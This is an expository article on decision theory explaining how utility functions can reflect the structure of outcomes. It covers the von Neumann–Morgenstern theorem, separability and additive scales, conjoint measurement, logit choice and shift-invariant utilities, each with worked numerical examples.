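# How a utility function can reflect the structure of outcomes

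## What does standard utility theory say about how outcomes are related?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible result of a choice, with higher numbers for results the agent likes better. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe how a rational agent chooses when she is unsure what will happen. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the highest total. The usual foundation for this rule is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

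Outcomes tend to be related in obvious ways. Two apples are one apple and another apple, and a salary of $50,000 is almost the same as one of $50,001. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem does not use these relations. Its outcomes are labels with no structure, so an agent can satisfy all its axioms while valuing two apples less than one. Further axioms are needed if utility is to reflect how outcomes are built. Proposals for doing this come from decision theory, measurement theory (the study of when numbers can represent qualities such as length), value theory and reinforcement learning.

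### Ranking outcomes and measuring the gaps between them

An outcome is a complete description of what results from a choice. "Two apples" is shorthand for an outcome that also includes whether the agent is hungry and whether she already has a bowl of apples at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), to prefer A to B is to take A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of one apple and a 70% chance of four.

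Suppose an agent has only ranked a finite list of outcomes, with no gaps or cycles. Utilities that represent her ranking always exist, because any numbers in the right order will do. If she prefers three apples to two and two to one, the utilities 1, 2 and 3 for one, two and three apples describe her preferences as well as 1, 2 and 900 do. Such utilities are called ordinal because they represent only the order of her preferences.

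Ordinal utilities are not enough to rank lotteries, as an example in the encyclopedia shows. Suppose lottery L gives an even chance of two outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and lottery M gives an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. L averages 3 and M averages 2.5, so L seems better. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new utilities are equally valid, but M now averages 5 and seems better than L.

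This was a serious problem for expected utility, because ordinalist economists held that there was nothing to utility beyond the order of outcomes. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey solved the problem in 1926 by recognizing that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about her utilities than just how she orders the outcomes, and von Neumann later rediscovered this solution.

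In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how much she likes Bangkok relative to the other two by offering her either Bangkok for sure or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the chance of Cardiff until she has no preference. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Someone else with the same ranking might have no preference at 1/10, and for her Bangkok would be barely better than Amsterdam. Utility that measures the gaps between outcomes in this way is called cardinal. The numbers given to the two endpoints are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

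### The axioms and the theorem

The holiday example assumes that people judge lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions on preferences between lotteries.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
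- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she mixes A and B each with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, she ranks the two mixtures just as she ranked A and B.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. That function is her VNM utility. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

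The proof that u exists follows the holiday example. It assigns utility 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to her worst. By continuity, every other outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery with a chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst, so u(x) is defined as p. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery doesn't change how much she likes the whole. The lottery then reduces to a single overall chance of the best outcome, which equals the expected value of u, and she prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

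Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, proves the uniqueness clause in a similar way. Once the utilities of two outcomes that the agent does not find equally good are fixed, an indifference between lotteries determines the utility of each other outcome, including those better than both or worse than both.

Nothing in the axioms refers to what the outcomes are. They contain lotteries, a ranking of lotteries and the mixing of lotteries.

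### What the theorem leaves open about apples

Take an agent who is indifferent between two apples for sure and an even chance of one apple or four. Two apples are then the certainty equivalent of that lottery, the sure outcome she finds exactly as good as it, and her utilities must satisfy

u(2) = ½u(1) + ½u(4).

So u(2) lies halfway between u(1) and u(4). The lottery yields two and a half apples on average, yet she would exchange it for two, so her utility does not rise by the same amount with each additional apple.

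The theorem alone does not determine whether two apples are worth twice as much to her as one. If u(1) = 10 and u(4) = 20, then u(2) = 15, which is less than twice u(1). If u(1) = 0.5 and u(4) = 1.5, then u(2) = 1, which is exactly twice u(1). Both scales describe the same agent. The question has a meaning only if "no apples" is also an outcome and serves as the baseline. Two apples are then worth twice as much as one exactly when she is indifferent between one apple for sure and an even chance of none or two. Her indifference about the one-or-four lottery does not determine whether she is, or where three apples fall on the scale.

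In fact, any assignment of numbers to outcomes can be a VNM utility function. For example, an agent could assign u(1) = 7, u(2) = −3, u(3) = 7.2 and u(4) = 0 to one, two, three and four apples, and rank lotteries by the expected value of those numbers. Her preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. They are continuous because the expected value of a mixture of two lotteries takes every value between theirs as the probabilities change. They satisfy independence because whatever two mixtures share adds the same amount to both expected values, so it doesn't affect their ranking. She therefore meets all four axioms, and the numbers are her VNM utility. She prefers one apple to two, and she prefers an even chance of two or three apples to four for certain.

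The encyclopedia describes expected utility theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. She makes no mistake on that account, though most people would find her strange.

The theorem puts very few constraints on utilities. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) describes the utilities of m options as a list of m real numbers, and treats lists that represent the same preferences as a single point. Unless an agent is indifferent to everything, choosing a zero and a unit fixes two of the m numbers. With a thousand outcomes, her preferences determine the other 998, and the axioms do not relate any of them to any other.

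Most card games are scored by adding up points, so a player can work out what a whole position is worth from the value of its pieces. This additivity comes from the scoring, but people who first meet utility through card games can easily mistake it for a property of utility. Even in card games, utility may not be additive. In a match to 100 points, a player on 98 who cares only about winning gains as much from two more points as from twenty.

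The LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory* cautions that VNM utility measures the value of outcomes and was never meant to measure the value of items. *Pinpointing Utility*, another essay on the site, calls utilities "monolithic" and gives an example. Someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1/500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale. She is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. The axioms then imply that she is indifferent between certain sun and a 1/150 chance of being a whale, since 1/500 divided by 0.3 is 1/150. They don't imply that a day with two sandwiches is worth a 1/250 chance of being a whale, because the second sandwich may be worth less than the first. They also don't imply that sun and a sandwich together are worth the sum of each alone, since she may have learned as a child that bread in the sun is bad.

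### What the numbers measure

Scholars disagree about how much a gap in VNM utility signifies. The encyclopedia treats it as a distance in desirability, but *Expected utility* (2002) cites two much warier views. The statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing VNM utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".

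A person's VNM utility can differ from their opinion of how good outcomes are, as an example adapted from *Pinpointing Utility* shows. Suppose a man with twenty years left to live thinks each further year is as good as the one before. He can have a treatment that doubles his remaining years with probability 60% and otherwise kills him. If his VNM utility were proportional to years, the treatment would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 40 = 24, compared with 20 without it, and he would take it. Many people would refuse. A man who refuses can still think each year is equally good, but his VNM utility, which represents only which bets he would accept, is then not proportional to years. His opinion about the years could instead be measured on an additive scale, which is based on how outcomes combine and not on bets.

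### The one operation that utility respects

There is one way of putting things together that VNM utility always follows, and that is mixing. Write pL + (1−p)M for the lottery that gives lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise, and write U for the expected utility of a lottery. Then

U(pL + (1−p)M) = pU(L) + (1−p)U(M).

The plus sign on the left side of the equation mixes lotteries. Half an apple-lottery plus half a pear-lottery is a coin toss between an apple and a pear, so the agent never gets both. Composition, written ⊕, puts an apple and a pear in the same basket. The equation does not specify how the utility of that basket relates to the utilities of the apple and the pear.

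Functions that obey the equation are called "mixture-preserving". *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) embeds lotteries in a vector space and matches each mixture-preserving function with exactly one affine function there, that is, a linear function plus a constant. With three outcomes, we can draw this. The lotteries fill a triangle with the sure outcomes at its corners, and expected utility is a flat sheet above the triangle. The sheet's heights at the corners determine its height everywhere else, but the corner heights can take any values, which is the apple problem in geometric form.

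Even this one equation restricts preferences substantially, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. In a version of his example with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2500, 66 pay $2400 and one pays nothing. Many of them also prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2500 to one in which 34 pay $2400, where the remaining tickets in each pay nothing. For an expected utility maximiser, the first preference means that 0.34u($2400) exceeds 0.33u($2500) + 0.01u($0), and the second means the reverse, so no utility function allows both. Whether such people are irrational remains contested.

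### Utility as a structure-preserving map

The equation above makes utility a homomorphism, which is a map that carries an operation on one set of things, here mixing, over to an operation on another. Length is the standard example, because when two rods are laid end to end, the length of the joined rod is the sum of their lengths. Suppes, in *measurement theory and engineering*, explains that theories of measurement rest on maps of this kind. They rarely use the stricter isomorphism, which would have to assign different numbers to different objects, even to rods of equal length or outcomes that are equally good.

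Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, applies the idea directly to utility. If the set of things to choose from has algebraic operations, he finds it "quite natural" for utility to be compatible with them, which makes it a morphism, or structure-preserving map. He then recovers the VNM axioms. He treats lotteries as vectors and requires that the preference between two of them stay the same when both are multiplied by a positive number or when the same vector is added to both. If y is at least as good as x, then λy is at least as good as λx, and so λy + (1−λ)z is at least as good as λx + (1−λ)z, which is the independence axiom. A third requirement, which rules out infinitely large differences in value, takes the place of the continuity axiom.

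The derivation adds probabilities, so it covers only mixing. Extending the idea to baskets requires a separate argument. The usual defence of independence is that the prizes of a lottery exclude each other, so they cannot affect each other's value. This defence doesn't apply to goods in the same basket, such as bread and butter, which can affect each other's value and are bought together for that reason.

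So each further operation needs its own axiom, and each axiom removes some of the freedom to choose utilities at the corners of the triangle. Similarity between outcomes also needs its own axiom because, as Hosoya notes, the VNM theorem requires no topology on outcomes, meaning no notion of which outcomes are near each other. For composition, the simplest axiom requires that u(x ⊕ y) = u(x) + u(y). The agent with u(1) = 7 and u(2) = −3 does not satisfy this on that scale, since two apples would need a utility of 14.

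## When is the value of a whole the sum of the values of its parts?

The agent who assigns 7 to one apple and −3 to two is not using an additive scale, which is a value function v with v(x ⊕ y) = v(x) + v(y). Without lotteries only the order of the numbers matters, so we can replace them with any others in the same order. She ranks three apples first, then one, then four, then two, and no additive scale gives that order. On an additive scale, two apples are worth 2v(apple) and three are worth 3v(apple). Because she prefers one apple to two, v(apple) must be greater than 2v(apple), so v(apple) is negative. Three apples would then be worth less than one, which contradicts her ranking.

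So whether an additive scale exists depends on how the agent ranks sure outcomes. The condition that matters most is separability.

### Joining outcomes

An agent's preferences are separable when, for all outcomes x, y and z,

x is at least as good as y exactly when x ⊕ z is at least as good as y ⊕ z.

The same must hold when z is joined on the left, because the order of joining can matter, as with dinner and a film. Preferences that have an additive scale meet this condition, since adding v(z) to both v(x) and v(y) does not change which is larger.

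For many ordinary preferences, the value of a whole can't be the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a man prefers an apple to a pear, but once he has an apple he would rather have a pear than a second apple. If values added, the first preference would require v(apple) > v(pear). The second would require v(apple) + v(pear) > v(apple) + v(apple), and so v(pear) > v(apple), which contradicts the first. Rescaling can't remove the contradiction, because it follows from his ranking alone. He can still have a VNM utility function, such as one that assigns 2 to a pear, 3 to an apple, 4 to two apples and 5 to one of each, but the parts must interact in that function.

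*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) shows that separability is also sufficient, given some background assumptions. The paper studies people who play unrelated games at the same time, such as poker and rock-paper-scissors on a game night, and adds up each player's payoffs from the separate games. Adding payoffs makes sense if they are money. If they are utilities, adding them needs a justification, because sums of ordinal utilities have no meaning and VNM utilities depend on preferences between lotteries, which the paper does not assume. The paper therefore starts from physical outcomes and writes x ⊕ y for the outcome of getting x from one game and y from another. It assumes the following.

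- The player is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- The outcomes form a connected space, which roughly means that there are no gaps between them, and some countable set of outcomes comes arbitrarily close to every other.
- Her preferences and the operation ⊕ are continuous, so small changes in the parts make only small changes to the whole and to how she ranks it.
- The operation is associative: (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z is the same outcome as x ⊕ (y ⊕ z).
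- Her preferences are separable.

She therefore has a continuous additive scale, unique up to multiplication by a positive number. It also follows, without being assumed, that the order of joining is irrelevant to her, since v(x) + v(y) equals v(y) + v(x).

### Building a scale by hand

Suppose a shopper's preferences between baskets of fruit are separable, and we give one apple the value 1. Two apples then have the value 2. If she finds a pear as good as two apples, the pear also gets 2. If she finds a melon as good as a pear and three apples, it gets 5, so a basket with a melon and a pear gets 7. She should then find that basket as good as seven apples, even if she has never compared them. Separability guarantees this because replacing the melon with a pear and three apples leaves the basket as good as before, and so does replacing each pear with two apples.

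A mango might not be worth a whole number of apples. If she finds one mango better than three apples but worse than four, we can ask her about ten mangoes. If she finds ten better than 34 apples but worse than 35, a mango is worth between 3.4 and 3.5 apples, and larger batches narrow the range. People can measure a rod's length in the same way, by laying copies of it end to end alongside copies of a shorter rod.

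Taking the pear as the unit would halve all of these values and change nothing else. But we can't add a constant, because if we added 1 to every value, an apple would have value 2 and two apples would have value 3 instead of 4. We can therefore choose the unit of an additive scale but not its zero, which is the value of any outcome that makes no difference when joined to another, such as an empty basket. So "a pear is worth twice as much as an apple" has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on lotteries.

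The example also shows that separability is a demanding condition. If a pear is as good as two apples, then a hundred pears are as good as two hundred apples, and a shopper who already has ninety-nine pears must still value the next one at two apples. A shopper who gets tired of pears therefore has no additive scale for baskets. The condition is more plausible for prizes from unrelated games, but as Sandomirskiy and colleagues note, it still excludes wealth effects, so a player who has just won a fortune at poker must rank the prizes at the next table as she did before.

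Separable preferences may not be representable as a sum of values if they aren't continuous. Imagine someone who always prefers the basket with more pears and looks at apples only to break ties. Her preferences are separable, but no number of apples makes up for a pear. If an apple had a positive value, a pear would have to be worth more than any multiple of it, and no real number is that large.

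### Why separability is enough

The proof in Sandomirskiy and colleagues starts from any scale that puts the outcomes in the right order, then adjusts the spacing between values until the value of two joined outcomes is the sum of their separate values.

The first step uses Gérard Debreu's theorem from the 1950s that continuous preferences on a space of this kind have a continuous ordinal representation, which we can call w. Because the outcomes have no gaps, the values of w fill an interval.

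The second step carries the operation over from outcomes to numbers. For numbers s and t in the interval, take any outcomes x and y with w(x) = s and w(y) = t, and define s ⊞ t = w(x ⊕ y). Separability ensures that the result does not depend on which outcomes we pick. If x′ has the same score as x, the agent finds them equally good, so x′ ⊕ y is as good as x ⊕ y and has the same score. The same argument applies to y. Separability also makes ⊞ strictly increasing in both numbers, and ⊞ inherits associativity and continuity from ⊕.

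The third step is a theorem that János Aczél published in 1948. Any continuous, associative and strictly increasing operation on an interval is addition on a different scale. In symbols, there is a continuous, strictly increasing function φ with

φ(s ⊞ t) = φ(s) + φ(t).

Setting v(x) = φ(w(x)) gives the additive scale.

For example, suppose we had first scored the shopper's apple at 2, her pear at 4, her melon at 32, and a basket with a melon and a pear at 128. These scores are in the right order, but joining baskets multiplies them instead of adding them, since 4 × 32 = 128. So φ is the logarithm to base 2, which turns 2, 4, 32 and 128 into 1, 2, 5 and 7, the values we found by hand.

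It remains to show that the scale is unique. Suppose v and v′ are both additive and both rank outcomes as she does. Then v′ = ψ(v) for some increasing function ψ, and additivity gives

ψ(a + b) = ψ(a) + ψ(b).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that ψ(2a) = 2ψ(a), that ψ(a/3) = ψ(a)/3, and likewise for every fractional multiple of a. Because ψ is increasing, these values determine it everywhere, so ψ(a) = ca for some positive c.

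Aczél's theorem also shows that choosing addition over another rule is less of a commitment than it seems. Someone might combine payoffs x and y into the cube root of x³ + y³, but if he measures every payoff by its cube, he is adding. The theorem does not apply to averaging, which is not associative, so the value of a whole would depend on how we group its parts. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 8 gives 4, but averaging 0 with 8 and the result with 0 gives 2.

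### Outcomes as lists of attributes

Most people can compare two full-time jobs on attributes such as salary and days of leave, but they cannot combine them into a third job the way they can join two baskets into a bigger one. For a long time, this inability to combine things seemed to rule out measuring them properly. The physicist Norman Campbell, quoted in the article *Fundamental Measurement*, wrote in 1920 that we can measure weight and length perfectly because there is a physical process for adding them. In 1940, a British committee that included Campbell concluded on similar grounds that psychological attributes could not be measured scientifically.

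Debreu, in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, in a paper of 1964, independently found a way around this. Their approach, now known as conjoint measurement, uses comparisons between whole combinations of attributes to measure all the attributes at once. If an outcome is a list (x₁, …, xₙ), the aim is a value function of the form

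v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

with a separate scale for each attribute.

Suppose a woman is comparing jobs, and we give a salary of $40,000 and leave of 20 days the value 0 each. She tells us that she finds three pairs of jobs equally good:

- $44,000 with 20 days, and $40,000 with 25 days;
- $49,000 with 20 days, and $44,000 with 25 days;
- $40,000 with 32 days, and $44,000 with 25 days.

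If $40,000 and 20 days are each worth 0, and 25 days are worth 1, then the first pair implies that $44,000 is also worth 1. The second pair implies that $49,000 is worth 2, and the third implies that 32 days are also worth 2. The value of each job is the sum of the values of its salary and its days.

| Leave | $40,000 | $44,000 | $49,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 days | 1 | 2 | 3 |
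| 32 days | 2 | 3 | 4 |

She needs a $4,000 raise for the first step in value and a further $5,000 for the second, so her salary scale has diminishing returns, which the shopper's scale for pears could not have. Additivity across attributes doesn't restrict the shape of each scale, because it doesn't involve adding one salary to another.

The scales are also less definite than the shopper's. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, notes that we can multiply the total by any positive number and add any constant. As with VNM utility, we can compare only the gaps, so one raise can be worth twice as much to her as another, but a job with value 4 is not twice as good as one with value 2. In the passage that *Fundamental Measurement* quotes, Luce and Tukey described this difference by saying that joining quantities of a single kind leads to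 a ratio scale, while comparing pairs of two kinds leads to an interval scale.

Analysts use additive value functions when an organisation has to weigh several criteria. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, treats the additive value function as the central model of multiple criteria decision making and presents several techniques for assessing it.

### Two attributes and three

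When outcomes are lists of attributes, separability means that if two outcomes have the same level of some attribute, changing that shared level does not change which outcome is better. A commuter's preferences violate this if she prefers owning a car to owning a bicycle when she has ten gallons of petrol in the garage, but prefers the bicycle when she has none. Her ranking of the vehicles depends on the fuel, so no sum of a vehicle score and a fuel score can represent her preferences.

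Wakker shows that when at least three attributes matter to the agent, preferences have a continuous additive form if and only if they are complete, transitive, continuous and separable. He extends Debreu's theorem by dropping the assumption that a countable set of levels comes arbitrarily close to all the others.

With two attributes, separability is much weaker. It requires only that the job-seeker's ranking of salaries not depend on her leave, and that her ranking of leave not depend on her salary. Anyone who always wants more of both meets this condition, even if their preferences are not additive. In the table, $44,000 with 32 days and $49,000 with 25 days both have the value 3, which implies that she finds them equally good. Her three answers don't imply this. She might want to spend six weeks a year with family abroad, which takes about thirty days of leave and a salary of at least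 $42,000. She could then give the same three answers and still prefer $44,000 with 32 days, because it is the only one of the two jobs that allows the trip.

An additive form therefore needs an extra condition, called the Thomsen condition. In Wakker's version, if (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, v) is as good as (c, t), then (a, v) must be as good as (c, s). If a, b and c are $44,000, $40,000 and $49,000, and s, t and v are 25, 20 and 32 days, the condition requires her to be indifferent between $44,000 with 32 days and $49,000 with 25 days, which is the missing comparison.

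Debreu approached the problem geometrically. On a chart with salary on one axis and leave on the other, curves connect jobs that are equally good. The preferences are additive if we can stretch the axes until the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and these curves form three families of parallel straight lines. Debreu explains that curves we can straighten this way form a hexagon around any point. In the table, the hexagon around the job with $44,000 and 25 days consists of three equally good pairs, worth 1, 2 and 3. If the woman wants to make the trip abroad, the jobs in the last pair are no longer equally good, so the hexagon doesn't close.

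A third attribute makes the extra condition unnecessary, because the other two can be measured against it. Suppose the jobs also differ in commuting time, and that cutting the commute from 60 to 40 minutes is worth as much to her as the raise from $40,000 to $44,000. Since that raise is worth as much as the step from 20 to 25 days, the shorter commute is worth that step too. By separability, these exchanges hold at any level of the remaining attribute. So $44,000, 32 days and 60 minutes is as good as $40,000, 32 days and 40 minutes. That is as good as $49,000, 20 days and 40 minutes, because her indifference between those salary and leave packages cannot depend on the commute. This in turn is as good as $49,000, 25 days and 60 minutes, so the hexagon closes. If the trip abroad matters to her, she must violate separability somewhere along this chain.

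Checking every attribute or group of attributes for separability would be laborious, but the economist Terence Gorman showed in 1968 that checking overlapping groups is enough. If a job seeker's trade-offs between salary and leave do not depend on the commute, and her trade-offs between leave and the commute do not depend on salary, then her trade-offs between salary and the commute do not depend on leave. This result requires a strict form of separability. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples where it fails under a looser form, which allows a preference to become indifference, but never to reverse, as the other attributes change.

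In a 1971 book, Luce, David Krantz, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky replaced Debreu's continuity with algebraic assumptions. One is solvability, which in this case means that if one salary is too low and another too high to make up for some loss of leave, a salary between them is exactly right. The other is the Archimedean axiom, which rules out improvements so great that no number of smaller steps could match them. Wakker argues that their approach is better. It covers every case that Debreu's does and some others, and Wakker supplies the missing proof that it also yields continuous scales when preferences are continuous. He also warns that although observations cannot refute continuity alone, they can refute it in combination with the other conditions, and he gives an example in which they do so without refuting any of the conditions separately. Solvability has a similar problem, to a lesser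 degree.

Real data consist of finitely many comparisons, which complicates the theory. According to Wakker, the exact conditions for an additive form on finite sets make up an infinite list, so there is no straightforward way to test them all. The scale also may not be unique, a problem that *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines. Suppose only four jobs exist, with salaries of $40,000 or $44,000 and leave of 20 or 25 days, and the woman prefers $44,000 with 20 days to $40,000 with 25 days. The raise is then worth more to her than the extra leave, but it could be worth 1.1 times or a hundred times as much.

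### Choices that vary

All of these results assume that the agent has definite preferences, but people often choose differently when they face the same options again. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) derives an additive scale from the probabilities of such choices. Each action on a menu leads to an outcome, and a rule gives the probability that the agent chooses each action. When two unrelated choices lead to outcomes x and y, the combined outcome is x ⊕ y, and combining x with a neutral outcome leaves x unchanged. The rule must meet four conditions.

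- Monotonicity: if one action's outcome is at least as good as another's, the first action is at least as probable.
- Continuity: small changes in outcomes make small changes in probabilities.
- Positivity: every action has some chance.
- Decomposability: in two unrelated choices, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of their separate probabilities.

"At least as good" here refers to an ordering of outcomes that the analyst supplies, and which may leave some pairs unranked. The theorem is that the chooser then has a continuous additive scale u, and picks action a with probability

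exp(u(xₐ)) / Σ exp(u(x_b)),

where xₐ is the outcome of a and the sum covers every action b in the menu. Economists know this formula as the logit rule. The theorem does not require ⊕ to be associative or the order of joining to be irrelevant.

A simple test shows where the exponentials come from. A student earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and chooses the right answer with probability 2/3. By decomposability, she gets two questions right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Suppose the test also has a third question, worth 2 points. Getting only that question right earns 2 points, and so does getting only the other two right, so by monotonicity these results are equally probable. If p is her chance of getting the 2-point question right, then p × 1/9 = (1 − p) × 4/9, so p = 4/5. The odds of a right answer are therefore 2 to 1 for one point and 4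 to 1 for two points. Adding points multiplies the odds, as it must if the probabilities are exponential in an additive scale.

Randomness also fixes the unit of u, which would be arbitrary if choices were deterministic. Each unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so each of the student's points is worth about 0.69 units. Together, the conditions are surprisingly restrictive. In an example from Sandomirskiy and colleagues, a person faces a menu with payoffs of 0, 2 and 7 and chooses the worst option 5% of the time. Monotonicity alone implies that he chooses the best option at least 47.5% of the time. If decomposability also holds, he must choose it 83.8% of the time.

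The operation need not resemble addition. In another of their examples, each outcome is a normally distributed (Gaussian) sum of money, which the chooser describes by its mean m and standard deviation σ. When two such rewards are independent, joining them adds their means and their variances, so the standard deviation of the total is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Every continuous additive scale then has the form

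u(m, σ) = βm + γσ²,

where γ is zero or negative if the chooser dislikes variance. Take β = 1 and γ = −0.1. A reward with mean 3 and standard deviation 3 has the value 2.1, and one with mean 5 and standard deviation 4 has the value 3.4. Together they have mean 8 and standard deviation 5, with a value of 5.5, which is the sum. Someone who instead subtracted half the standard deviation from the mean would value the two rewards at 1.5 and 3 but the combination at 5.5. She may have good reasons for disliking spread in that way, but she has no additive scale for independent rewards. In this example the rewards are risky but the chooser treats each distribution as a single outcome, so it leaves open how an additive scale for sure outcomes relates to preferences between lotteries.

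The theorem also rules out probit, a popular model in which the chooser adds normally distributed noise to the value of each option and picks the highest. Someone who follows it chooses a payoff of 1 over 0 about 76% of the time. If he faces two such choices and treats the four combinations as a single menu, he chooses the 1 in the first of them about 79% of the time, even though the second choice is unrelated. Adding separate noise to each choice removes this effect, but then someone who faces one choice between 0 and 9 and two between 0 and 6 is more likely to end up with only the 9 than with only the two 6s, which total 12.

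The paper acknowledges that decomposability may be too strong for real people, because a student who gets the first question right is more likely to get the second right. When outcomes are lists of quantities such as money and time, a weaker condition can replace it, requiring only that adding an unrelated choice doesn't change the probabilities for an existing one. People who meet this condition behave like a random mixture of logit choosers, each with their own additive scale.

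Even so, separate choices don't prove that values are separable. People often make decisions one at a time out of habit, and *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* cites a 2019 experiment in which most subjects treated combined games separately even when doing so cost them money. An additive scale fitted to such choices may reflect how the subjects simplify their decisions rather than how they value the combined outcomes.

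## What follows if transforming every outcome leaves preferences unchanged?

An agent with separable preferences can ignore whatever two sure outcomes have in common. When choosing between lotteries, she may also be able to ignore a change that affects every prize. In *Utility Functions Invariant with Respect to Some Classes of Shifts*, Chudziak gives the example of an investor choosing between bonds whose profits depend on inflation, so each bond is a lottery over sums of money. A seller might take the same number of euros off the price of every bond, which adds that number to every possible profit. Or a government might announce a capital gains tax, which cuts every possible profit by the same percentage. After either change, the investor might rank the bonds as before, or he might prefer a different one.

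A transformation g turns each outcome x into an outcome g(x). Applying g to a lottery replaces every prize but keeps the probabilities the same. An agent's preferences are invariant under g if she always ranks two transformed lotteries the way she ranks the originals. She may still care whether g is applied. For example, the investor would welcome the discount even if it didn't change which bond he chose.

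### The invariance equation

Suppose the agent's VNM utility is u. The expected utility of a transformed lottery is the average of u(g(x)) over the original prizes x. So the function that assigns u(g(x)) to each x ranks the original lotteries as she ranks the transformed ones. If her preferences are invariant, those two rankings are the same, which makes this function another VNM utility for the same preferences. VNM utilities are unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so there are numbers K and L, with K positive, such that

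u(g(x)) = K·u(x) + L

for every outcome x. As Chudziak shows, this holds for any set of outcomes and any transformation, and the converse is true as well. If the equation holds, transforming two lotteries multiplies both expected utilities by K and adds L to both, so their order does not change.

We can also test invariance by asking about certainty equivalents. If c is the certainty equivalent of a lottery, then u(c) is the average of the prizes' utilities. By the equation, u(g(c)) is then the average of the transformed prizes' utilities, so g(c) is the certainty equivalent of the transformed lottery. Abbas (2007), in *Invariant Utility Functions and Certain Equivalent Transformations*, shows that for continuous monotonic transformations, only invariant utility functions have this property.

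One such transformation adds one apple to every prize. The agent who assigned 7, −3 and 7.2 to one, two and three apples does not have invariant preferences under it, because she prefers one apple to two but not two to three. If an agent's preferences are invariant and her utilities for none, one and two apples are 0, 1 and 1.8, then L must be 1 and K must be 0.8. Three apples are then worth 0.8 × 1.8 + 1 = 2.44 and four are worth 2.952. Her preferences among lotteries over none, one and two apples therefore determine all her other preferences.

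### Adding the same amount to every prize

With money, we can add any amount t to every prize. K and L may depend on t, so the equation becomes

u(x + t) = K(t)·u(x) + L(t).

A second paper by the same author, *Utility functions invariant with respect to some classes of transformations* (2013), credits Johann Pfanzagl with the main result. In 1959, Pfanzagl showed that a continuous utility function satisfies this equation for every t if and only if it is linear, u(x) = cx + b, or exponential, u(x) = c·aˣ + b.

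To see why, suppose first that K(t) is 1 for every t, and choose the scale so that u(0) = 0. Then L(t) = u(t), so u(x + t) = u(x) + u(t). This is Cauchy's equation, the same equation used to show that additive scales are unique, so u(x) is a multiple of x.

Suppose instead that K(s) differs from 1 for some amount s. Adding s and then t has the same result as adding t and then s. Applying the equation in both orders gives

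L(t)(1 − K(s)) = L(s)(1 − K(t)).

If we write d for L(s)/(1 − K(s)), then L(t) = d(1 − K(t)) for every t. Substituting this into the equation gives

u(x + t) − d = K(t)(u(x) − d).

So each increase of t multiplies the distance between u and d by the same factor wherever it starts, and the only continuous functions that do this are exponential.

With u(x) = −2^(−x), an even chance of 0 or 1 has an expected utility of −0.75 and a certainty equivalent of 0.415. Adding 3 to both prizes gives an even chance of 3 or 4, with a certainty equivalent of 3.415, which is exactly 3 more. If utility is instead the square root of x, the certainty equivalents are 0.25 and 3.48, which differ by more than 3. So someone with square-root utility prefers 0.4 for certain to an even chance of 0 or 1, but prefers an even chance of 3 or 4 to 3.4 for certain.

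Economists say that linear and exponential utilities have constant absolute risk aversion. An agent with the exponential utility above would accept 0.085 less than the average prize to avoid the gamble, with or without the extra 3. An agent with square-root utility would give up 0.25 without the extra 3 and 0.018 with it.

Many people take a given gamble more readily as they get richer, but invariance under shifts rules this out. Suppose an agent's utility is −2^(−x), where x is her wealth in thousands of dollars. With no wealth, her utility is −1. Losing $1,000 would lower it to −2, and no prize could raise it above 0, so she turns down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. By invariance, she would also turn it down if she were a billionaire.

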